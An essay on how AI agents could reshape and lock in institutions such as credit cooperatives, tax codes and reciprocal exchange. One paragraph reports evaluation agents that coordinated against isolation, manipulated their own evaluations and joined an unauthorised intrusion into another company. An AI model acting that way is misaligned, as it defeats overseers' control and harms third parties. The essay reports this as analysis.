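# How dominant populations of AI agents could lock in economic and political institutions

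## The claim and the concepts behind it

AI agents are AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and can trade, negotiate or communicate without a person approving each step. Companies use them to write software and run experiments, and some shoppers let them pay at online checkouts. Markets, courts, banks and elections, on the other hand, grew up among people, who read slowly, get tired and remember how their neighbours behaved last year. If agents come to do most of the trading, administering and persuading, the rules of these institutions may change to suit them, and people who go on dealing with one another in the old ways may find that it pays less and less. The claim that this could happen, and that the result could be close to permanent, has four steps:

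1. Dominance: AI agents become the dominant population in an institution, the group whose abilities and volume of activity determine which rules work there, whether or not it is the largest group.
2. Refitting: those who write the rules adapt them to the agents' speed, memory and ways of communicating.
3. Unravelling: cooperation among unenhanced humans (people with ordinary abilities, without biomedical enhancement or close integration with AI) loses what made it worthwhile.
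4. Lock-in: the new rules become so costly to leave that people keep them even if most would prefer others.

An imaginary town's credit cooperative shows how the steps might connect. Members pool their savings and lend to one another. A committee of members meets weekly to decide on loans, and each borrower needs two neighbours to vouch for the debt. Suppose AI agents begin to make most of the deposits and loan requests, comparing the cooperative's rates with those of other lenders several times an hour and moving money accordingly. A weekly committee cannot keep up, so the board lets software set the rates and accepts collateral in place of a neighbour's word. Borrowers with collateral stop asking their neighbours, the habit of vouching dies out, and members who had only their reputation to offer lose access to cheap credit. Ten years later, nobody on the staff has ever judged a loan by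 hand, and every lender in the region connects to the cooperative through the new system. The members could still vote to restore the old rules, but few would accept the disruption.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones happen. Agents might bring in most of the business and manage well under the Thursday rules. The board might rewrite the rules, but the neighbours might still vouch for each other. Or all of this might happen, and the members might reverse it at the next annual meeting. Someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones have occurred, should give the whole chain only about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That does not settle how much to worry, because part of the chain can also do harm. Rules that suit agents and resist reversal would matter even if human cooperation survived alongside them.

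The question is older than AI agents. Philosophers of human enhancement asked whether a society might rebuild its rules around people with enhanced abilities, at the expense of everyone else. Economists, beginning with Paul David and W. Brian Arthur in the 1980s, explained how arrangements persist after the reasons for them are gone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and thinking, and may serve people less once AI supplies both.

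### Institutions and who writes them

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), the economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction", and most later work builds on this definition. Institutions consist of formal rules (such as laws and constitutions), informal norms (such as conventions and codes of conduct), and the way people enforce both. In the cooperative, the by-law on voting is a formal rule. An understanding that nobody chases a debt in the month after a funeral is an informal norm, and a guarantor's embarrassment when a borrower defaults is part of the enforcement.

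The cooperative is an organisation, not an institution in this sense. North compares institutions to the rules of a game and organisations to its players, and lists cooperatives among the players. The difference matters here because the cooperative could prosper for decades under the same name and in the same building after the rules its members relied on had gone.

North's definition covers only rules that humans devise. Since agents may come to have rules of their own, "institution" here means any lasting set of rules, formal or informal, that shapes how people or agents deal with one another. The sociologist Petter Törnberg makes the same extension in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which applies North's distinction between formal rules and informal norms to populations of AI agents.

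In the part of his lecture most relevant to the refitting step, North argues that people usually create formal rules to serve whoever has the bargaining power to create them, rather than because the rules are good for society. If bargaining cost nothing, this would not affect efficiency, because the parties would always reach the arrangement that yields the most income. But specifying what is being exchanged and enforcing the agreement are expensive. North and a co-author estimated that such work took up 45 per cent of United States output in 1970. Software agents may do some of this work cheaply, such as comparing offers, drafting terms and checking performance, which is one reason to expect them to put pressure on existing rules.

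However, agents can exert pressure without having power over the rules. In the cooperative, the members hold the votes even though the agents bring the volume. The members will refit the cooperative only if they see a gain in doing so or if the agents' principals can threaten to take their money elsewhere.

### How far agents had got by late 2026

AI agents can dominate a population without being a majority. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of mixed populations and notes that even a small fraction of artificial agents can disproportionately affect how everyone behaves. Forty agents with large, fast-moving deposits could make the Thursday committee unworkable even if the other 860 members were people.

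Figures from late 2026 vary widely by type of work. OpenAI estimated that in October its coding agents, working without human help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

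In retail, by contrast, agents accounted for a tiny share of payments. The payment processor Stripe recorded 20 million dollars in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to New York Times reporting cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That was about 0.05% of the 40 billion dollars in total payments Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. But agents' orders were growing very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the payment-fraud firm's own network of merchants, put them at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season.

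Businesses can evidently start adapting to AI agents just because they expect agents to become dominant. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that retailers spent the year preparing their sites for agents, although only 23 per cent of adults trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them.

Greater capability in agents may sometimes weaken the case for refitting, however, because an agent that can use pages made for people reduces the need to build anything else. In Forter's data for the week of 7 September, stores' ordinary pages handled only 15 per cent of agents' orders, and the rest went through checkout protocols that OpenAI and Google had built for agents. By the week of 23 November, the ordinary pages handled 80 per cent. In between, Meta had released an agent called Muse, which fills in a store's forms as a shopper would, and by late November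 Muse was placing more than half of all agents' orders. Even so, Forter advises stores to stop blocking automated browsers wholesale and to publish prices and stock in a form that software can read.

### Self-enforcing cooperation

Cooperation is self-enforcing when it lasts because each party gains more by continuing than by cheating or leaving. North (1991) writes in *Institutions* that such cooperation is more likely when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved, and are few in number. It is hard to sustain among large numbers of strangers, or if the parties know which dealing will be their last.

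In an invented example, a borrower owes the cooperative 2,000 euros. Membership saves her 500 euros a year compared with her outside option, the best terms she could get by leaving and dealing with someone else, and she expects to need credit for six more years. Defaulting would gain her 2,000 euros but cost her 3,000 in future savings, so she repays without a court having to make her. Then an agent-run lender from outside the town offers terms nearly as good and ignores her reputation among her neighbours. Membership now saves her only 100 euros a year, or 600 in all. Although her character hasn't changed, she now gains by defaulting because staying on good terms with the town is worth less to her.

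The example depends on the outside lender ignoring her record. Agents that shared repayment histories would have the opposite effect, because lenders in every other town would learn of a default in one, and knowledge of past conduct is one of North's conditions for cooperation. Agents can also stabilise cooperation by cooperating themselves. Han and colleagues describe models in which a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation in the surrounding population, and experiments in which participants who cooperated unconditionally had the same effect on more self-interested people. However, the agents in these models follow fixed, simple rules, unlike a lending agent that adjusts its conduct for profit, and the benefit depends on assumptions about how people adapt.

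North's history of trade also suggests a reply to the unravelling step. As trade spread beyond the village, he recounts, personal ties and the threat of ostracism no longer sufficed, and complex exchange came to depend on impersonal enforcement of contracts. Self-enforcing cooperation among neighbours declined, and societies that built good courts grew richer. Replacing a neighbour's word with collateral may be another such shift. If so, much depends on whether people without capable agents can use the new form of enforcement. A borrower who has no collateral and faces a contract that only software can read in time has lost the old protection without gaining a new one.

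### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of railways. More than half of the world's routes use a track gauge that George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, although most engineers have favoured a broader one.

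Lock-in is a stronger condition than path dependence. Participants cannot leave a locked-in state without unacceptable losses, even if most would prefer another. The cooperative's committee may meet on Thursdays because Thursday was market day a century ago. That makes the meeting day path dependent, but a show of hands could move it to Wednesday. Automated lending would be much harder to undo. Following David, Puffert names three conditions behind such persistence: parts that have to fit together, benefits that grow as more participants use the same arrangement, and investments that are hard to recover. Loan software that must match the software of neighbouring lenders meets the first two, and training staff only on the new system meets the third.

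The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that such bad outcomes last. Puffert reports their view that people who can foresee a poor result and coordinate their choices have strong reason to avoid it, and can often profit by steering others away. On this view, if a remedy's cost exceeds its benefit, the apparently inferior arrangement is the best one available. The cooperative's members could apply this reasoning by having a small loan committee stay in practice, as insurance.

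Puffert answers that foresight is usually poor when a technique is new and its market untested. Both conditions fit AI agents well. He adds that an outcome may decide who wins and who loses, which matters as well as efficiency. Automated lending might produce more credit in total and still shut out the members who used to borrow on their reputation. Those members would be locked into a system that is worse for them, and nobody else would have a reason to pay to restore the old one.

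### Whom the agents act for

Talk of agents "dominating" an institution runs together three situations that call for different remedies.

Agents may act for human owners. The shopping agents in the Forter data buy on a shopper's behalf, and OpenAI's September company post *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In the cooperative, each member would have an agent that haggles for her. Rules changed to fit such agents might suit most members well but would disadvantage those with a poor agent or none. Ownership can also become nominal. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

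Agents may instead pursue goals of their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to work in isolation. By Törnberg's account, they divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is still far from a case in which agents hold deposits and lend for purposes that no member of the cooperative chose. But OpenAI had not assigned these aims, and better bargaining by the agents' nominal owners would not have corrected them.

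The remaining possibility is that a few people control many agents. Han and colleagues point out that models of mixed populations typically treat artificial agents as independent of one another, whereas real agents may belong to a single company or work for one interest group. If the cooperative admitted agents as members with one vote each, an investor with a thousand agents could outvote all nine hundred townspeople. Perfectly obedient agents would make this worse, and the natural remedy is to limit what one person may control.

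These concepts overlap in practice. Each shopper who used Muse in November 2026 had an agent acting for her, but one company, Meta, built that agent, and it placed 53 per cent of agents' orders on Forter's network in Black Friday week. Muse is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees on the purchases the agent makes.

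## How rules come to be set for the most capable participants

A shop changes what its customers must be able to do when it rebuilds its checkout for use by software, as does a lender when it stops letting neighbours vouch for borrowers. Philosophers studied such changes in the 1990s in work on genetics.

### The choice of a cooperative framework

A farmhand who reads poorly may manage well in a village where people settle their affairs by talking, but has a disability in a city where renting a room means signing a ten-page lease. The philosopher Daniel Wikler pointed out in 1979 that whether someone counts as able depends on how well their traits match the forms of cooperation around them. Allen Buchanan's *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996) built on this point by distinguishing defects from disabilities.

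*From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice by Buchanan, Wikler and two co-authors, developed the idea of a dominant cooperative framework. This framework consists of the large institutions in which most of a society's work, exchange and government take place. Its entry requirements are the abilities a person needs to take full part. Reading is one today, and technical standards for AI agents could add others. Because people design the framework and can redesign it, the book treats the choice of framework as a question of justice. Most theorists had asked how to divide what cooperation produces, but not who gets to cooperate.

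Two interests conflict in this choice. People who would struggle to meet the entry requirements have an interest in inclusion, because full participation gives them standing as equals. Everyone also has what the book calls a maximizing interest, an interest in the most productive and rewarding scheme "in which he or she can participate effectively". These interests conflict because the scheme that fits this description differs from person to person. A fast reader's best scheme may rely on long, precise contracts, while a slow reader's best scheme uses short ones. If the society chooses short contracts, the fast reader loses income, and if it chooses long ones, the slow reader is excluded. To balance the two interests, the book tentatively proposes first bringing as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation, then giving productivity more weight.

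No framework could include everyone fully. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* explains, one design rarely suits everyone, and each additional design costs more. But the cost depends heavily on timing. A ramp adds little to the price of a new building, whereas fitting ramps and lifts into a nineteenth-century walk-up is difficult and expensive. A lender that designs its software from the start to serve people without agents too will probably spend less than one that adds this option ten years later.

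Richard Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002), doubts that any of this calls for new theory. Every society has contained people of differing ability, he argues, and a theory that tells the better-off to help the worse-off already covers those whom a framework excludes. He regards inclusion as part of the old problem of fair division, because dividing the benefits of cooperation fairly requires comparing different ways of cooperating. He also thinks talk of a "dominant" framework suggests one large decision, when real decisions are piecemeal. A government might use taxes and regulation to create paid jobs for people with severe intellectual disabilities without redesigning the economy.

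Arneson would settle such cases by the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose that automated lending saves 800 of the credit cooperative's members 50 euros a year each, and costs 100 poorer members, who used to borrow on their reputation, 300 euros each. The gains come to 40,000 euros and the losses to 30,000, so the change is worthwhile if every euro counts equally. If each euro lost by the poorer members counts one and a half times as much, the losses count as 45,000 and outweigh the gains. Euros are a crude stand-in, since Arneson measures how well people's lives go. He admits that he does not know the right weight, only that it lies between no extra weight and absolute priority for the worst off. He rejects the book's suggestion of a "good enough" level because he sees no special point on the scale from a terrible life to an excellent one,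 and because strict priority for those below such a point could require vast spending for tiny gains.

The cooperative could also automate and use the savings to pay the hundred people who lose out 300 euros each, leaving 10,000 euros. Whether that is enough compensation depends on how much of their loss was money. Someone who used to have influence in town may not see a yearly cheque as a replacement for it, and that loss enters into the priority view only if whoever applies the view remembers to count it.

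Arneson is persuasive on the theory, but his remark about piecemeal decisions is less reassuring than it sounds, because many small decisions over time can produce a framework that nobody considered as a whole.

### From exclusion to loss of liberty

Wikler later drew a harsher conclusion, in a chapter of the book *Human Enhancement*. Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, a blog post, reproduces its central passages, and the argument runs as follows:

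1. Competence is relative to surroundings. People with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow to themselves on certain farms, but they do when they move to the city.
2. The majority arranges society to suit itself, and in doing so makes its less able members incompetent.
3. A humane society may limit the liberties of people who are incompetent in this sense, to protect them from serious or irreversible harm, while leaving them as much free choice as it safely can.
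4. If some people enhanced their intelligence and arranged society to suit themselves, people of ordinary ability would be in the position that people with mild intellectual disabilities are in now.
5. The enhanced would therefore be within their rights to limit the liberties of everyone else.

Wikler concludes that they would have that right ("In a word: yes"). Much of the argument's force comes from consistency. Most people accept guardianship for others, and Wikler asks whether they would object to it only because it now applied to them.

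The philosopher Michael Gentzel replies on classical liberal grounds. He accepts that liberal principles let competent people restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that those principles let enhanced people do the same to people of ordinary ability.

Joseph Roberts's account of competence in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2017) suggests why a liberal might draw the line at sufficient competence. For Roberts, competent people can acquire knowledge, choose means that suit their ends, and form and revise a plan of life, each to a sufficient degree. Anyone who meets this threshold gains a right against interference, which rules out blocking their choices, delaying them, or repeatedly checking their competence. The right holds however far other people exceed the threshold, and enhanced people can't override it by saying that they would choose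 better. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, on medical consent, defines competence as the ability to understand and appreciate the relevant information, whether the resulting choice is wise or foolish.

This defeats any claim to rule that rests on superior intelligence alone. It is a weaker objection to Wikler's second step, in which the majority changes the tasks while people's abilities stay the same. On Roberts's account, the threshold rises with the riskiness of the decision. If enhanced people wrote contracts under which a family could lose its house by overlooking one clause, signing would become riskier and the threshold would rise. If the contracts also became too complicated to understand, ordinary people would fail the test of understanding as well, and the enhanced could end up in charge without giving up any liberal principle.

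Some people disagree that the stakes should affect the standard for competence. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), Govert den Hartogh describes the standard view as one in which assessors look at a person's relevant abilities without considering the decision she is about to make. If this view is right, raising the stakes of a contract cannot by itself make anyone incompetent to sign it, and Gentzel's reply is stronger.

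Even on Roberts's account, losing liberty in one area need not mean losing it in many others. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* (the title's term is now out of favour) criticises the legal tradition that treats competence as all or nothing, and defends laws under which a guardian decides only some matters. Someone who could not follow an enhanced lender's contract might need help with loans and still decide where to live, whom to marry and how to vote. Wikler's conclusion is therefore most plausible when applied one domain at a time, beginning with finance and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences and the rules are easy to complicate.

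Inequality can also arise in a way that does not depend on competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* describes the worry that people with enhanced minds might claim wider rights for themselves, in proportion to their capacities. Gentzel's defence of ordinary people's existing liberties would not prevent this.

### A tax too complicated to work out by hand

Ordinary software has already removed one limit on how complicated a rule can be. When Americans filled in their tax returns with pencil and paper, Congress avoided imposing very complex calculations on many of them because it thought the burden unreasonable. According to Lawrence Zelenak's *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), this restraint weakened and then disappeared as tax software replaced the pencil, and Congress imposed calculations of unprecedented complexity on many taxpayers.

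This can happen without anyone meaning to exclude people. In a hypothetical country, the tax form takes a few minutes to complete. Each year legislators consider a refinement, such as a credit that shrinks as income rises, which would make the average taxpayer 3 euros better off but add 20 minutes of arithmetic. If people value their time at 15 euros an hour, the arithmetic costs them 5 euros, so the legislators reject the refinement. Then banks start giving away software that does the arithmetic. Most people no longer have to do the extra work, so the refinement passes, as do 29 more like it over the following decades.

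After thirty refinements, a taxpayer with free software is 90 euros a year better off than under the old form. A taxpayer working by hand gets the same 90 euros but spends ten extra hours, worth 150 euros, on the return, and is 60 euros worse off. Each refinement was reasonable when it passed, but nobody had to decide whether to add ten hours of arithmetic for everyone without software, a proposal that might well have failed.

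Exclusion could then lead to a mild loss of liberty. People who filed by hand would make more mistakes and pay more fines, and a legislature trying to protect them might require everyone to file through approved software.

The history supports this mechanism but doesn't prove it. A writer for the Tax Policy Center, a research group, asked a congressional staff member why people would put up with a very complex measure that the tax-writing committee had just approved. "Turbo Tax," he replied, naming the best-known tax program. The writer also quotes a suggestion that Congress might have acted sooner on the alternative minimum tax, a parallel tax calculation that had come to apply to much of the population, if taxpayers had needed an accountant instead of a 50-dollar program. But the writer concedes that there is probably no way to prove such a link. Congress has other reasons to complicate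 taxes, and a complex code may distribute the burden better than a simple one.

Zelenak is most concerned about the people who do have the software. He writes that the income tax becomes a "black box" for them. They can file a correct return, but they cannot see how working more hours or selling a house will change what they owe, which makes it harder to plan and weakens the tax's political legitimacy.

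### Where AI agents differ from enhanced people

Wikler and Buchanan wrote about differences among human beings, but part of their reasoning easily applies to AI agents, because how well a person's abilities suit a set of rules does not depend on who or what prompted the rules. Tax software has little or no intelligence, yet it changed what legislators were willing to ask of taxpayers. A lending agent that can read a 400-page contract in a second likewise frees lenders to write one.

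The moral side of Buchanan's argument applies less well to AI agents. In the conflict he describes, the able have a legitimate interest of their own in a more productive scheme, the maximizing interest. An agent that borrows on a shopkeeper's behalf has no such interest to add to hers, so the conflict is between people with good agents and people with poor ones or none. If an agent pursued its own goals, it would also matter whether it had moral standing, which philosophers usually tie to the capacity for pleasure and pain or for practical reasoning. If agents lack moral standing, only the benefits to people count in favour of a more productive scheme, and the maximizing interest cannot justify a scheme that leaves most people worse off.

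Wikler's final step also depends on the enhanced being a majority of citizens, who can pass laws and appoint guardians. AI agents can't vote, so people would have to restrict one another's liberties because of the agents. They could refuse, at least as long as ordinary citizens keep their political influence.

Agents also may not demand as much adaptation as Wikler's enhanced majority. Wikler assumes that the majority will arrange things to suit itself, and a clever person may find slow procedures tedious. But an agent such as Muse can work with forms made for people, although its owners may still press for faster ones.

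Perhaps the most important difference between AI agents and enhanced people is that others can borrow an agent's abilities. An enhanced neighbour can't lend out her memory, and she has limited time to help others, but a company can run copies of the same agent for millions of customers. Wikler's ordinary citizens would face a more capable class, whereas a person dealing with a lender's agent could use an agent of her own.

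### Representation by one's own agent

The main reply to the worry that rules will become too complex for people is that people's own agents can help them. Few people could argue their own appeal in a high court, and hiring a lawyer does not make them any less citizens. If a contract is too complex for a person to read, their agent can read it, explain it and negotiate better terms. Sarah Lawsky, in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (2024), argues that language models and specialised programming languages now make it realistic to write much of tax law in formal symbols. Programs could then automatically explain how the law applies and test statutes for consistency. Such explanations could help people see inside the black box that Zelenak describes.

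Losing a skill is not necessarily bad. Now that sailors have GPS, few can navigate by the stars, but they reach port more reliably. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues use this example in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) to distinguish losing a skill from losing power. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. By this definition, a taxpayer is disempowered if her software misleads her about her choices, but not if she has only forgotten how to do the arithmetic.

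Their definition also covers an easily missed failure, in which a person understands the facts and knows what she values, but her actions don't express those values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but has no time to write to the planners might ask an AI to draft her comment, and the comment might misstate her position.

To see how often AI use carries such risks, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another gave the rest separate ratings, on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments and take over value-laden actions. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, which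 is a fairly loose test on such a short scale.

Severe cases were rare. The assistant showed severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, and found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and regretting actions the assistant had shaped in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user had adopted a value judgment at odds with their own. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, because they could see only single conversations and people may never return to report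 a regret.

The risk varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. This is encouraging for a taxpayer who wants her return done correctly, but less so for someone who asks an agent whether to sell the family house or what to give up in a dispute with a brother, because a good representative in such matters has to know what the client cares about.

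For most everyday use, the study supports the reply from representation, but only indirectly. The users were mostly talking to an assistant, not sending an agent to bargain with another person's agent, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone got a better or worse deal. They studied one company's product, and two of the four authors worked for that company.

The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Approval fell well below average where users showed regret over their actions, but it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false. Competition might therefore fail to produce faithful agents, since a company that improved its agent by following such ratings could make it more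 popular but less faithful. The share of conversations with this potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not separate changes in the assistant from changes in who was leaving ratings.

A representative's employer may also profit from the complexity that makes a representative necessary. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation but at What Cost* reports that three firms handled nearly 90 per cent of the returns that Americans filed electronically for themselves, and that the largest had an interest in keeping the tax code complex. Suppose the banks in the invented country start charging for the software. A taxpayer facing ten hours of arithmetic will pay up to 150 euros to avoid it. If the price is between 90 and 150 euros, she will buy the software but be worse off than she was under the original form. She can lose everything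 she gained from the refinements this way, even if her agent serves her perfectly in every return it files.

Public or non-profit agents could hold that price down. Zelenak proposes a remedy that does not depend on the agent, which is for Congress to avoid passing or keeping complex calculations that apply to large numbers of people. Legislators in the invented country would have to keep counting the 20 minutes as a burden even after almost nobody spent them. They would then reject all thirty refinements, and every taxpayer with free software would forgo 90 euros a year so that people could still do without the software.

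## When cooperation among people stops being sustainable

People can stop cooperating even when they can follow the rules without software. The borrower in the credit cooperative understood its by-laws but did better by defaulting once an outside lender offered nearly the same terms. Game theory can show how good an outside offer must be before cooperation fails, and how one person's departure affects those who stay.

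### The condition for cooperation

Suppose two shopkeepers agree to mind each other's shops on their days off. If both keep the agreement, each gains R, the reward, every week. A shopkeeper who accepts help but doesn't return it gains T, the temptation, which is larger than R. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single week each shopkeeper does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, each gains less than R.

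Repetition can protect the agreement because a cheated partner can end it. Each shopkeeper then gets only the outside option, w, which might be the value of a day off minus a temporary worker's wage. The strength of this deterrent depends on the weight people put on the future, written δ. If δ is 0.8, a gain next week counts for 80 per cent of the same gain today. The weight is lower for people who are impatient or expect to move away.

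A shopkeeper who always cooperates gets R every week, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If she cheats, she gets T once and w in every later week, which is worth T + δw/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts only if cheating is worth no more than cooperating, which requires

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δw, or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − w).

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and the payoff when both cheat is 1. If the outside option, w, is also worth 1, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 when w is 2 and to 0.8 when w is 2.5. When w is 3, the threshold is 1, so cooperation cannot last among people who discount the future at all.

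Cooperation can therefore fail even when it is the best arrangement for both parties. With w at 2.5, shopkeepers whose δ is 0.75 would each get 3 a week by cooperating and 2.5 if they stopped dealing with each other. But neither can trust the other to resist a one-off gain of 5.

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda prove a general version of this result in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* (2009). When people have a fixed outside option that is better than mutual cheating, they must value the future more to keep cooperating. An uncertain option with the same average value may raise this requirement less, if the uncertainty adds more to the value of continuing to cooperate than to the value of being punished. An AI service with steady prices could therefore make cooperation harder to sustain than one with erratic prices and the same average price.

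### How a few departures can end a scheme

So far, R has been fixed, but many forms of cooperation become more valuable as more people take part. If a hundred shopkeepers join a scheme for covering days off, each can easily find a partner whose free days match her own. This is harder if only twenty join. Let R be 1 + 2m, where m is the share of shopkeepers in the scheme. When everyone joins, R is 3, as before.

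Suppose w is 2 and δ is 0.8. Cooperation is then sustainable only if R is at least 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, which requires m to be at least 0.8. The scheme fails if more than twenty shopkeepers leave.

Now thirty shopkeepers who sell mostly online acquire AI agents that can run their shops for a day. The agents are worth 3.2 a week to them, slightly more than the scheme, so they leave. R falls to 2.4 for the other seventy. That is still better than their outside option, but no longer enough to deter cheating, so the scheme collapses. Sixty of them hire temporary workers instead and get 2 each. The other ten sell goods that no temporary worker knows how to handle, and they get 1 each.

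In total, the thirty who left have gained 6 a week and the seventy who stayed have lost 80. The ten without a usable outside option have lost the most, although they were the most reliable partners. An R of 1.8 would have been enough to keep them honest because they had nowhere else to go, but R reaches 1.8 only if forty shopkeepers take part, and there are only ten of them.

The thirty can also lose later. Suppose the company behind the agents raises its prices once the scheme has ended, temporary workers become more expensive too, and w falls to 1.5 for everyone who can use it. All hundred shopkeepers would then be better off in the old scheme. But with w at 1.5, cooperation requires an R of 2.2, so at least sixty must return together. A shopkeeper who returned alone would have nobody to cover for her, and a group of fifty would soon break up.

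Returning may be harder still if people have lost the skills that cooperation required. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes several theories on which people who hand enough decisions to AI may lose the skills and institutions they would need to take those decisions back. If the shopkeepers had forgotten how to run one another's shops, so that R was only 0.5 + 2m, eighty-five of them would have to return at the same time.

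The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If T fell along with R and always stayed 2 above it, the scheme would need seventy-five members to survive and fifty to restart. A threshold exists only if each person's benefit rises with the number taking part. Two sisters who mind each other's shops, for example, lose nothing when the rest of the street buys agents. Restarting also depends on how easily people can coordinate. Sixty shopkeepers on one street could probably agree at a single meeting to return together, but sixty per cent of a country's borrowers could not.

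### Kranton's model of favours and markets

In *Reciprocal Exchange*, Rachel Kranton (1996) models why people in some places get goods and jobs through friends and relatives while people elsewhere buy from strangers, and why either practice can last when the other would serve people better.

Each person in the model produces one good and wants different goods at different times. People who trade on the market use money and have to search for a seller. People in reciprocal exchange have a single partner, whose needs and costs they know, and each produces for the other on request. They don't have to search, but they can get only what their partner makes.

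No court enforces the promise to exchange these favours. The promise is hardest to keep when a person wants nothing from her partner that day, but her partner wants something burdensome to produce. She will help only if the burden is no greater than what she would lose by giving up the relationship and trading on the market instead.

Market exchange and exchange between regular partners undermine each other. When more people use the market, buyers and sellers find each other more easily, so a person who lets her partner down has a better alternative. Partners can then rely on each other only for smaller favours, which makes the relationship less valuable. If more people rely on partners instead, trades are harder to find in the market, so losing a partner hurts more and people will do more to keep one.

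In Kranton's model, some people die in each period, and the newcomers who replace them choose whichever kind of exchange served people better in the period before. If the market starts above a critical size, it eventually replaces reciprocal exchange, and if it starts below that size, it disappears. Reciprocal exchange is the better system when goods are close substitutes, because a partner can then usually supply something useful. The market is better when people's needs are specific. In either case, a population can end up with the worse system because of where it started.

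Departures from the shopkeepers' scheme reduce R, but in Kranton's model people who leave reciprocal exchange also improve the outside option, which is the market. AI agents could strengthen that effect. A small market in her model is unattractive because buyers waste time looking for sellers. If agents did the searching, even a small market could be attractive enough to break up reciprocal exchange.

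However, Kranton assumes part of the irreversibility. In the model, people who have entered the market know nothing about anyone else and can never form a partnership again, so only newcomers can revive reciprocal exchange. In reality, people who switch to a commercial lender still know their neighbours.

Her main example of markets displacing mutual aid is the !Kung, a people of the Kalahari desert described by the anthropologist John Yellen. Hunters shared meat from large kills, which obliged the recipients to return the favour later. Huts faced the centre of the camp and hearths stood outside, so everyone could see what everyone else had. After Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, the !Kung began to hoard goods instead of relying on gifts. They turned their huts away from the centre and moved their hearths indoors, apparently to hide what they owned. They also took up farming,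 which Yellen did not consider more efficient than hunting and gathering.

This sequence fits the model, and the move indoors suggests that people knew they were breaking an old rule. But this is one people's history, and several things changed at once. Trade brought goods that no !Kung partner could have supplied, so some !Kung may have abandoned sharing because they preferred what they could buy. In that case, losing the old system would be much less unfortunate.

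Kranton's other main example runs in the opposite direction. Diane Singerman found that people in Cairo used personal connections to get jobs, credit and subsidised goods, which left less for anyone who applied without connections and so gave each person more reason to cultivate them. Informal cooperation is therefore not always the weaker system, and it is not always worth saving.

Mutual insurance in poor villages is probably the closest parallel to the credit cooperative. In *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity* (2002), Thomas and Worrall model villagers who help one another through bad years, each giving only if the help she expects in return is worth more to her than what she gives up. A lender that paid out reliably in bad years would weaken that motive, as the outside lender did for the cooperative's borrower. Whether villagers ended up safer would depend on whether the lender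 stayed.

### When being able to leave helps

An outside option can also support cooperation, because people who can leave do not have to put up with cheats. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that the loss of this option helped to explain China's famine of 1958 to 1962. He reasoned that once the government made membership of farming communes compulsory, hard-working farmers could no longer threaten to leave, so others could shirk safely. Other economists dispute his account.

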